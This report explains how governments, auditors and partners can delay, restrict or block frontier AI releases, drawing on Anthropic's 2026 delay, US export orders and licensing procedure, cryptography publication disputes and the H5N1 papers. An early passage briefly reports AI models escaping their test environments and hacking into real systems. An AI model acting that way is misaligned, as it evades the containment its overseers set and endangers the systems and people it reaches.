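# How governments and independent reviewers can delay or block an AI model's release

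## What it means for an outsider to delay or block a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions or looking for flaws in a computer system. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the leading developers. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, so an arrangement that covers "frontier models" covers a different set each year.

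Governments and independent reviewers care about the release of such models because many of their abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or harmful uses. For example, a model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers find them. No federal AI statute in the United States requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Even so, some models have been released to only a few customers, and others have been withdrawn within days of launch, because an outside party wanted this. An outside party here is anyone not under the developer's management, such as a government body, a testing institute, an auditor or a business partner.

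### The steps of a release

A developer first trains the model, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Later stages shape how it behaves. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The company's own staff use the model before it is released, meaning made available to people outside the company. This internal use also carries risks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recalls a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems.

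Trusted partners usually come next. These organisations receive a model before the general public does, often so that they can test it or repair their own defences. After them come paying users, who reach the model over the internet. The model runs on computers that the company owns or rents, and users receive only its answers. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. Few models pass through every step. Many of the strongest never become downloadable, and a developer that favours open weights may publish them on the first day. Giving a model to a small group first and to more people later is called a staged release.

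The difference between the last two steps determines how late an outsider can intervene. A company that serves a model over the internet still holds the weights, so it can switch the model off for everybody, cut off one customer, or tighten the safeguards that stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic switched off its newest models in June 2026 after an export order from the US government, as Wheatley reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can take down its own download page but cannot reach the copies, which their holders can duplicate, run offline and retrain until the safeguards are gone. A licence may forbid all this, but enforcing it would mean finding and suing each offender. An outsider can therefore still act after a hosted model is released, but has to act before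 an open model's weights are published. A thief who steals the weights of a hosted model can use them just as freely, which is one reason the security of weights comes up so often in disputes about timing.

### Review, advice, delay, choice of customers and block

People speak loosely of governments "vetting" or "holding" a model, and the words cover several different powers.

The power to review lets an outsider examine a model before release. The reviewer may run tests, read the developer's own results or interview staff, but none of this delays the launch. The power to advise lets an outsider make recommendations based on what they know, such as fixing a safeguard, waiting a month or leaving out a feature, which the company can accept or reject.

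An outsider that can only delay a release can postpone it for a limited period, after which the company can launch the model even if the outsider has said nothing. If the outsider can block the release, the company needs its agreement and cannot launch while it stays silent.

An outsider can also allow a model's release but choose which customers get access. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For an excluded company, the effect is the same as a block, though the developer has still launched its product, with fewer buyers than it wanted.

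In practice, these powers overlap. If a company promises not to launch until a review is over, the reviewer can delay the launch, whatever the agreement calls that power. Anyone who can renew a delay without limit can block the release.

News reports do not always make clear which power somebody used. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and electronic intelligence, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. The article also says that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". Rejecting a model sounds like a block, but pulling one back might mean a withdrawal after launch, a postponement, or a request that the company agreed to. VandeHei names neither the models nor the means. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA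 they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, summarises the story for another outlet, which had not independently verified it. If VandeHei is right, the NSA reviews models and has some influence on their timing, but it remains unknown whether it could stop one against the developer's will.

### Why a company complies when no law obliges it

Delaying a release puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, calls a six-week delay very substantial because the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that accepts such a delay without a legal duty must have some other reason, and several are possible.

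Reputation is the most diffuse of them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such conversations those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This account comes from the chief executive whose strategy it describes, so it deserves some caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever Anthropic values, so rivals may overrate how much recruits care. The larger limit for an outsider is that reputation can push a company towards caution in general but is a poor tool for getting a particular model held back until a particular fault is repaired.

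Governments can apply pressure more precisely through contracts. An agency that buys AI services can require a review before it buys, or it can buy from another company. The more a company needs the sale, the more pressure this puts on it. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion on the stock market in November 2026, can bear the loss of a federal customer more easily than a start-up could.

Some agencies also know things that the company cannot find out. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The danger of such a result depends partly on which systems rely on the threatened encryption and on what foreign intelligence services can already do, and much of that is secret. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill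 and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis, and some of its best tools are highly classified. A developer that wants the agency's help therefore has good reason to maintain a good relationship with it. Officials can also warn that a release is dangerous without being free to say why, so the developer may have to accept such a warning without seeing the evidence.

Developers may also comply with a request because they fear something worse if they refuse. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that senior officials spent a day urging Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 voluntarily, and imposed export controls when persuasion failed. Every developer that has since received a "voluntary" request from the same officials knows that export controls can follow a refusal. Lawyers use the term jawboning for this kind of pressure, in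 which a government pushes a private party to do something the government has not ordered by law.

Finally, a contract is the only source of leverage discussed here that a court will enforce for a private outsider. A developer can promise an evaluator access to its models, or promise a partner that it will not launch before a certain test is complete. But the outsider gets only what the developer agreed to give. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as organisations whose evaluators work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". That access gives them broad power to review, but it doesn't imply a power to veto a launch, which ordinary employees don't have either.

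### A hard example: Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the release of its next model by at least six weeks. The company had been under heavy outside pressure to slow down. Does the delay count as one that outsiders imposed?

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, according to the passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The delay was mainly to improve the security around its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend and value. Some coverage described this as a delayed release. Johnson's article describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, and Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) uses "release" in the headline but "training"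 in the text. The model did not exist yet, so there was nothing to release. Customers kept every model they already had, as Rojas noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

Johnson also quotes the same essay on two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and stop harmful requests, fell short of the standard it wanted. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, made this pause the main news. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it did more testing. The company therefore held back at three different points, and the six-week delay came at the earliest of them.

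Amodei presents the decision as Anthropic's own, writing "We recently decided". He says the company acted proactively and not in response to a safety or security incident. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the same account and adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its own progress on safety by January.

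Many outsiders wanted Anthropic to slow down. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined internal data and interviewed staff at the company's invitation. Weeks before the announcement, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. None of the reports describes the protesters, the coalition or METR as having a part in the decision.

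Government involvement is harder to rule out, but on the public evidence Anthropic decided alone. VandeHei reports that officials had been talking to the labs about encryption since the summer and had asked them to pause that work. Nolan notes that rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic were circulating the weekend before the announcement. Mowshowitz remarks that the company's hands are sometimes forced "in ways that are not obvious". Amodei's denial concerns incidents and does not address whether an official had asked for anything. All of this is circumstantial. The reported request was about encryption research, which is narrower than pretraining a general model, and VandeHei does not connect it with the six weeks. Mowshowitz's remark is about Anthropic's record in general, and he gives no evidence about this case.

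An outside channel needs an identifiable party that makes a request or decision about a particular model, and whose act changes what the company does. Anthropic's delay does not qualify, because no outside party could extend it, shorten it or trade it for something else. If Anthropic had changed its mind on 1 December and started pretraining that afternoon, it would have looked foolish, which matters, but it would have needed nobody's permission and broken no reported agreement. The protesters asked for a ban on a whole method of research and got a six-week postponement of one training run, on terms that the company wrote.

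Protests work on a company's reputation, one of the levers listed earlier, and they may well have influenced Amodei. Reputation can explain why a company gives in to a demand, but not everyone who is pleased with the outcome caused it. New facts could still change how this case is classified. If it emerged that the NSA had asked Anthropic to wait until January, the same six weeks would become a delay at a government's request. Outsiders cannot even be sure that the company gave anything up, because only the company knows what it had planned for November. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to the later stages of training anyway.

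### What "short of binding law" includes

The least forceful way to delay a release is to ask the company to wait. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted American systems secured before OpenAI and Anthropic shared new models with partners abroad. One government thus used a request to hold up another government's review. A company can refuse a request, at least on paper, and the public often can't tell what happened. VandeHei, for example, could not establish whether all the labs paused their encryption work when officials asked.

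Agreements put the commitments in writing. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Codes of practice are commitments that any company in an industry may sign. Contracts bind only the parties that made them.

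Old legal powers fit the phrase "short of binding law" less well, because an export order is binding law and a company that defies one risks penalties. Export orders still belong in this category because officials applied statutes that were not written for the release of AI models, so no legislature had settled when a model should wait, for how long, or who should hear an appeal. A statute that required a licence for every frontier model would fall outside the category, as do delays that a company chooses for itself.

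The first two of the eight cases predate modern AI. They are the export licences that the US government required for cryptography and the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012, whose publication government advisers tried to restrict. The next four are the testing agreements between AI companies and the American and British institutes, the thirty-day review in President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same month, and the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for customers whom the government had approved. The last two are auditors and the European code of practice. The cases are followed by proposals for a standing power to block a release, and by two questions that apply to every case: what gives an outsider the right to make a company wait, and how companies, governments or rivals can exploit that power for their own ends.

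## Export licences for dual-use goods, and the case of cryptography

In June 2026, American officials turned to export law to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. This law developed around dual-use goods such as machine tools, radars and chips. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad or to a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In a summary of its work, BIS (2024) said that export controls "are not export bans", because officials often decide that a sale serves American interests. But a licence requirement still lets officials block an export. The exporter cannot ship while waiting for a decision, and much of the procedure exists to limit that wait.

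### What counts as an item, and who needs a licence

The rules cover goods, software and technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that "technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something else, whether or not it is written down. A blueprint qualifies, and a conversation between engineers can too.

The exporter first has to classify the item. The Commerce Control List gives technical descriptions in numbered entries, and anything that falls under the rules but matches no entry is classified as EAR99. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the classification, the destination, the customer and the intended use. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that generally cannot receive American items without a licence.

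Most exports do not go through this process. In fiscal year 2023, American companies shipped $8.5 billion of goods under licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or 0.4 per cent of all exports, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. They shipped another $18.2 billion under licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for exporters who meet certain conditions.

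An exporter who is unsure how a product is classified can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Part 750*, the bureau's regulation on processing applications, requires a reply within 14 days. In 2023 the bureau answered 3,700 such requests and took 201 days on average. A company with a new kind of product could therefore wait more than half a year to learn whether to apply for a licence.

### From application to decision

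President Clinton set the timetable for licence decisions in Executive Order 12981 (*Administration of Export Controls*, Federal Register, 1995). The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Defense concentrates on military items and encryption, Energy on nuclear items, and State on a wider range that includes missiles, terrorism and sanctions. The Justice Department takes an interest in encryption and in equipment for secret wiretaps.

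BIS has nine days after registering an application to ask for more information, return it, approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to the other departments. A department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the legal basis. If it misses the deadline, it counts as having no objection. Disagreements move up through a series of committees. A Senate-confirmed official must sign a department's first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later one.

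| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 days | 9 days |
| Departmental review | Defense, Energy and State each make a recommendation | 30 days | 39 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 days | 53 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 days |
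| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 days |
| President | The President | 5 days to appeal, no limit for the decision | 90 days, then open |

These periods add up to the 90 days within which the government must resolve every application or refer it to the President. The President has no deadline, which later troubled judges in the cryptography cases. Resolving an application can take much longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while the applicant gathers missing information, while officials check on a foreign buyer, and while another government considers giving assurances about how the buyer will use the item. It can also stop while an applicant facing denial negotiates changes.

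Few disputes go far. In 2023 the Operating Committee heard 614 cases, and 45 of them went on to the assistant secretaries.

When BIS intends to deny a licence, it sends the applicant a written notice with the legal basis for the denial, whatever specific reasons national security allows, and any changes that might make approval possible. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS announces otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department.

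The process runs less smoothly than the timetable suggests. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, found that reviewing departments could not easily see everything BIS knew about the parties to a sale. Their officials sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, in which BIS shares more information. Defense officials also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and said those conditions were redundant or did not apply to the sale. The departments objected to learning of the removals afterwards, since a reviewer may approve a sale only because a condition limits how the buyer can use the item.

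### Approvals, denials and waiting times

BIS processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023. It approved 32,365 of them (85 per cent), returned 4,998 without a decision (13 per cent) and denied 580 (2 per cent). The average application took 38 days.

How strict the bureau looks depends on how one counts returned applications. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that leaving them out of the 2023 totals for exports to China raises the approval rate from 85 to 98 per cent. The returns belong with neither the approvals nor the denials, because some of those exporters turned out not to need a licence and could ship at once, while others had sent in faulty applications and had to start again.

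Waiting times have since grown. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025. A letter to the bureau that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July blames the bureau's present leadership for the delays and notes that the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff. However, the letter compares 2025 only with 2023. The average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the increase came before that leadership took over.

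Some applications also take much longer than the average. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports on an early 2026 survey of 31 exporters, most of them large semiconductor firms. More than half reported average waits of over 180 days, and several believed that officials were holding applications for China at the last stage until the bureau's leaders settled their policy. CSIS reached these firms through trade associations that want faster licensing, and firms with grievances had more reason to answer. Still, both sets of figures can be accurate, because the official average covers everything from aircraft parts to rifles, while the survey mostly covers chips.

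For a company in that queue, a delay differs little in practice from a block. A reviewing department that doesn't respond loses its say in the decision, but if BIS doesn't respond, the exporter still has no licence, even after 90 days.

### Foreign staff, private letters and new technologies

Export law can apply to technology that never leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export. Companies that employ many foreign researchers may therefore need licences to let their own staff work on a project. Officials can waive this requirement. For example, American companies have not needed a licence since October 2022 to share certain advanced chip technology with Chinese nationals in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's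 *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence for a named item or customer by sending it an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the usual pattern. The department suspects that a Chinese customer has links to weapons programmes, writes privately to the American firms that supply chips or chipmaking equipment, and often follows up with a public rule. The government does not publish the letters, so competitors may not know that a restriction exists, and outsiders cannot compare how the department treats different firms.

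The 2018 Act added a way to control technologies too new to be on any list. It requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security, through a process that involves several departments and public comment. The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on them. According to the text on FindLaw, these may include interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Officials can thus use an is-informed letter as a stopgap while they write a general rule.

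The bureau had applied this part of the Act to fairly narrow technologies. By the end of fiscal year 2023 it had identified 46, including four marine toxins that could be made into biological weapons. It controlled 45 of them jointly with other countries, and the one control that the United States imposed alone had expired in January 2023. The bureau also studied brain-computer interfaces, held a conference on them and decided that they needed no new controls. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied partly on the same section, but took the form of a letter to one company.

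### What a court can review

A company that loses a dispute with a federal agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or that skip required steps. That statute largely does not apply to export decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the statute's rule-making requirements and its chapter on judicial review, with exceptions for some enforcement cases. Congress included a similar exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the National Academies described as the only major export control statute to contain one.

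The exporter has little hope of enforcing the 90-day limit either. By its own terms, Clinton's order creates no right that a private party could enforce against the government. The U.S. Code records only the "sense" of Congress, a statement of opinion, that licensing should be consistent with that order, although CSIS describes the timetable as part of the 2018 Act and the Senate letter calls the limit statutory.

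A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave them. One of Anthropic's customers made the second argument in a suit against the June 2026 order. Judges in such cases ask whether the government had the power to act, and do not usually consider whether it used that power sensibly. The best-known constitutional challenges to export licensing came from people who wanted to publish computer code.

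### The dispute over cryptography papers

Cryptography is the science of writing messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work in secret. Then academics in the United States made several important discoveries, including public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had reasons to worry. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists the main ones: foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn something that helped them attack American codes. Some American equipment then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing replacements to last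 until 2030.

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium with several papers on new cryptographic methods when it received a letter from Joseph Meyer. He warned that the talks might break the Arms Export Control Act, under which military cryptography counted as a munition. Meyer gave only a home address but worked for the NSA. The agency's director denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the speakers included Stanford researchers, among them Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them, and the government took no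 action. In 2012 the Dutch government applied the same idea, that a scientific paper could need an export licence, to a manuscript on bird flu.

Officials also used patent law. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent. The Patent Office replied with a secrecy order, under which Davida could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he described the device to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no justification, end date or indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

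The NSA also had a less visible influence on cryptography, through research funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for much of the academic work in the field, and from 1977 it let the NSA read proposals, on the understanding that the NSF would disregard objections that came without reasons. In 1980 the NSA's director warned the NSF that publishing the likely results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The NSA offered to discuss funding the work itself. The NSF still approved Adleman's grant, but required him to report any result that might need to be secret and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

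### Voluntary review by the NSA

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected a compulsory system, in which authors would have had to send every cryptography paper to the NSA, because without security clearances they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought that researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

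Under a plan recommended in 1981, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could decline to take part or ignore the advice they received, so the NSA had no power to delay publication under the plan.

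Davida was the only member to dissent. In a minority report, he argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. The NSA could also use the group's report as evidence that the government needed to impose controls.

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the agency had handled about 46 papers, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It saw a national security problem in two of them, and both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein warned, though, that the conditions were unusual. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, the reviewing agency understood the subject as well as they did, and troublesome papers were rare.

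The record also gives little evidence of how the scheme would handle a major discovery. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. An author with such a result has the most to gain from publishing quickly and the least reason to ask for advice. Voluntary review mainly reaches people willing to cooperate, so finding two problem papers out of 46 doesn't show how many the field produced.

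Another weakness is that an agency may persuade a company not to publish a paper but have no control over other people who already have a copy. In a 1989 case, Xerox sent the NSA a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, on fast encryption in software. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. One of the paper's reviewers then passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

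### Weaker products for foreign customers

Davida's fear of compulsion came true for software exports. Researchers could publish papers freely, but anyone exporting encryption software needed a licence, and officials used this requirement to influence how companies designed their products.

An encryption system's strength depends partly on the length of its key, since an attacker can try every possible key. Each added bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. From 1992, the US government let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review. Stronger products generally needed individual licences. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everyone else.

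In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. His order allowed controls that would promote "the development of a key recovery management infrastructure". Key recovery lets someone other than the user, such as a company holding spare keys, unlock the data if the authorities have a lawful reason to read it. A company that promised to build products with key recovery could export 56-bit encryption in the meantime. At the end of 1998 the government dropped this condition for 56-bit products.

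Most of these permissions depended on a one-time technical review. A company submitted its product's technical details to the Commerce Department, and NSA specialists examined them. If the product passed, the company could ship it to a whole class of customers without asking again. This took much less time than getting a licence for every sale. It also gave officials great influence over products before they reached the market, because engineers who knew what would pass could design for it from the start. American companies were free to sell strong encryption at home, but maintaining a separate version for export cost money, so export rules affected domestic products as well.

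Foreign companies did not have to design their encryption products to pass American export review. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, many with keys longer than American companies could freely export. Foreign buyers could therefore get strong encryption from other suppliers despite the controls. The commercial cost to American companies is harder to measure. The National Research Council cautioned that lifting the controls would not by itself guarantee them a market abroad, partly because customers take time to build new products into their systems.

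Exporters still complain that licensing helps their foreign competitors. In the CSIS survey, 88 per cent of respondents said they had foreign competitors with comparable products, and more than half said they had lost business because of licensing delays. These are the firms' own accounts, and a company that loses a contract may prefer to blame the government. The cryptography case partly supports their complaint, because foreign encryption products were easy to find and test.

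Technical progress also weakened the controls. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 building a machine that found a 56-bit encryption key in under three days. After that, companies could hardly assure foreign banks that 56-bit encryption would protect their transfers.

### Whether code is speech

In 1994 the State Department allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk of code from it, even though the book printed the same code in full. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing that decision, and rejected Karn's argument that the restriction violated his right to free speech.

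Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition. Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the district court. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the result by two to one.

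The majority in *Bernstein v. United States* reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts accept such restraints only with strict safeguards, including a short and definite time limit and quick access to a judge. The export rules lacked both, because the 90-day limit ended with a referral to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review a denial. Officials also had no clear standards to apply. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer, and that its occasional use as expression did not entitle it to this protection.

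The ruling did not last. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that the printed textbook chapter containing encryption code needed no licence, but that most of the programs did. The district court sided with the government because it considered code functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The decision was narrower than the Ninth Circuit's. The government could still regulate what code does, and national security could outweigh the programmer's interest if the government showed a real harm. The court did not decide whether the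 licensing rules passed that test, because by then the rules had changed.

### The relaxation of 2000

In January 2000 the Commerce Department issued regulations that let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a one-time review. Retail products could also go to foreign governments. Anyone could post publicly available source code online without a review if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Exports to embargoed countries were still prohibited.

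The timing suggests that several pressures contributed to the change. When the White House announced it in September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's ruling was four months old, and more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. The litigation probably explains the generous treatment of source code, which was what Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. But neither case concerned finished commercial products, so the litigation cannot explain why the government also loosened controls on those. Foreign competition and the software industry's campaign in Congress are better explanations.

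By changing the rules, the government also avoided a final judgment on the old ones. The Ninth Circuit sent Bernstein's case back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003 after officials promised not to enforce the remaining rules against the kind of work Bernstein did. No appeals court left a binding decision that the licensing system itself was unconstitutional.

Encryption stayed on the Commerce Control List after the relaxation, and companies still ask the bureau to classify their products. In fiscal year 2023, more than two decades later, encryption accounted for 1,100 of the bureau's 3,700 classification requests.

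## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011, flu researchers and two leading journals faced objections from government advisers to a major discovery. Two laboratories had each made a form of bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers had provided little evidence of what happens in such cases.

The H5N1 virus mainly infects birds. People rarely catch it and hardly ever pass it on, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) report reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo showed that the virus could evolve to spread easily among mammals, which had not been known.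 Both teams used ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded both projects.

Fouchier described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In October, Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's team submitted its paper to *Nature*, according to a statement on the meeting of the NSABB (2012).

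### A request without legal force

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to assess the manuscripts. This committee of independent experts advises the Department of Health and Human Services and other federal bodies, and could not forbid publication. On 30 November it orally asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations, and it followed with a written request the next day, according to a statement by the journal's editor in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*.

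The public learned of the request on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the recommendations "non-binding". The board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain more fully the public health purpose of the work and their safety precautions. The government was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

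The board's decision was unanimous. Its members explained in *Science* in January 2012 that a full account could help a person, an organisation or a government make a similar virus for use as a weapon. They thought this danger outweighed the benefits of full publication, and acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. Health officials would still receive the main warning, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

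Leading virologists warned of censorship, as Ingham and Hautefeuille (2011) reported in *Scientists fight back in 'mutant flu' research row*. The editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, said that knowledge of the virus might be essential for developing treatments quickly. But the researchers and journals cooperated. According to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a member of Fouchier's team said the team had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, and *Nature* consulted the board about Kawaoka's paper. Both journals delayed publication.

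Money is part of the explanation. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that NIH funded the Rotterdam laboratory on terms that required even foreign institutions to follow the agency's policies and relevant US regulations. A laboratory that hopes for further grants has good reason to listen to its funder's advisers, even though these terms did not make the board's advice binding. The journals' reputations could also have suffered if somebody misused the research. Under such conditions, advice can delay publication, provided that everybody who has the paper follows it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish Ralph Merkle's encryption paper, but a single reviewer defeated the request by sharing the paper.

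### The pause and the board's reversal

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on trying to make highly dangerous bird flu viruses more transmissible in mammals, and on all experiments with H5N1 strains that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other federal agencies agreed to observe the pause in the work they conducted or funded. It lasted a year, until January 2013, as Charatsis recounts in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*.

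The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to discuss the papers. Under tight security, the participants read both the full versions and the shortened ones the board had wanted, and concluded that shortening would not work. Nobody had a system for sending the removed details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. The teams had also used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what they had removed. The participants preferred full publication, but wanted a public explanation of the research and a review of its safety and security first. They also asked the researchers to extend their pause.

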